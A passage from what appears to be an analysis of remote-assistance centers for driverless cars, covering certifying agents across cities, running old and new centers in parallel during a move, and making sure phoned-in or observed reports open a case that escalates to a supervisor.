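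Certifying agents by city shrinks the pool of people who can answer each request, which reduces the savings from a shared queue. Certifying each agent for more than one city limits this loss. If 60 agents on duty serve six cities and each is certified for two, every city can draw on 20 people. Requests that don't depend on local rules, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, could still go to all 60.

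A company that moves work between centers should assume that much of the old staff won't relocate. It would need to run both centers together until the new agents have passed their tests and the new links have kept working when a line is deliberately cut. Waymo's four locations give it some protection that Newark lacked, because a severed cable in Michigan needn't stop agents in Arizona from answering, as long as the remaining centers have enough people on duty.

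The check that Police Scotland lacked is easy to build for requests from cars, because the software logs them automatically. Reports that arrive some other way are more easily lost. An officer might phone about a car blocking a fire station, and the agent might note it on paper and then take the next call. Or an agent clearing a path might notice somebody lying on the sidewalk and have nowhere on the screen to record it. Every phone call should open a case automatically, and agents should have a button that opens one for anything else they see. If an open case has had no action after a few minutes, it should go to the shift supervisor.
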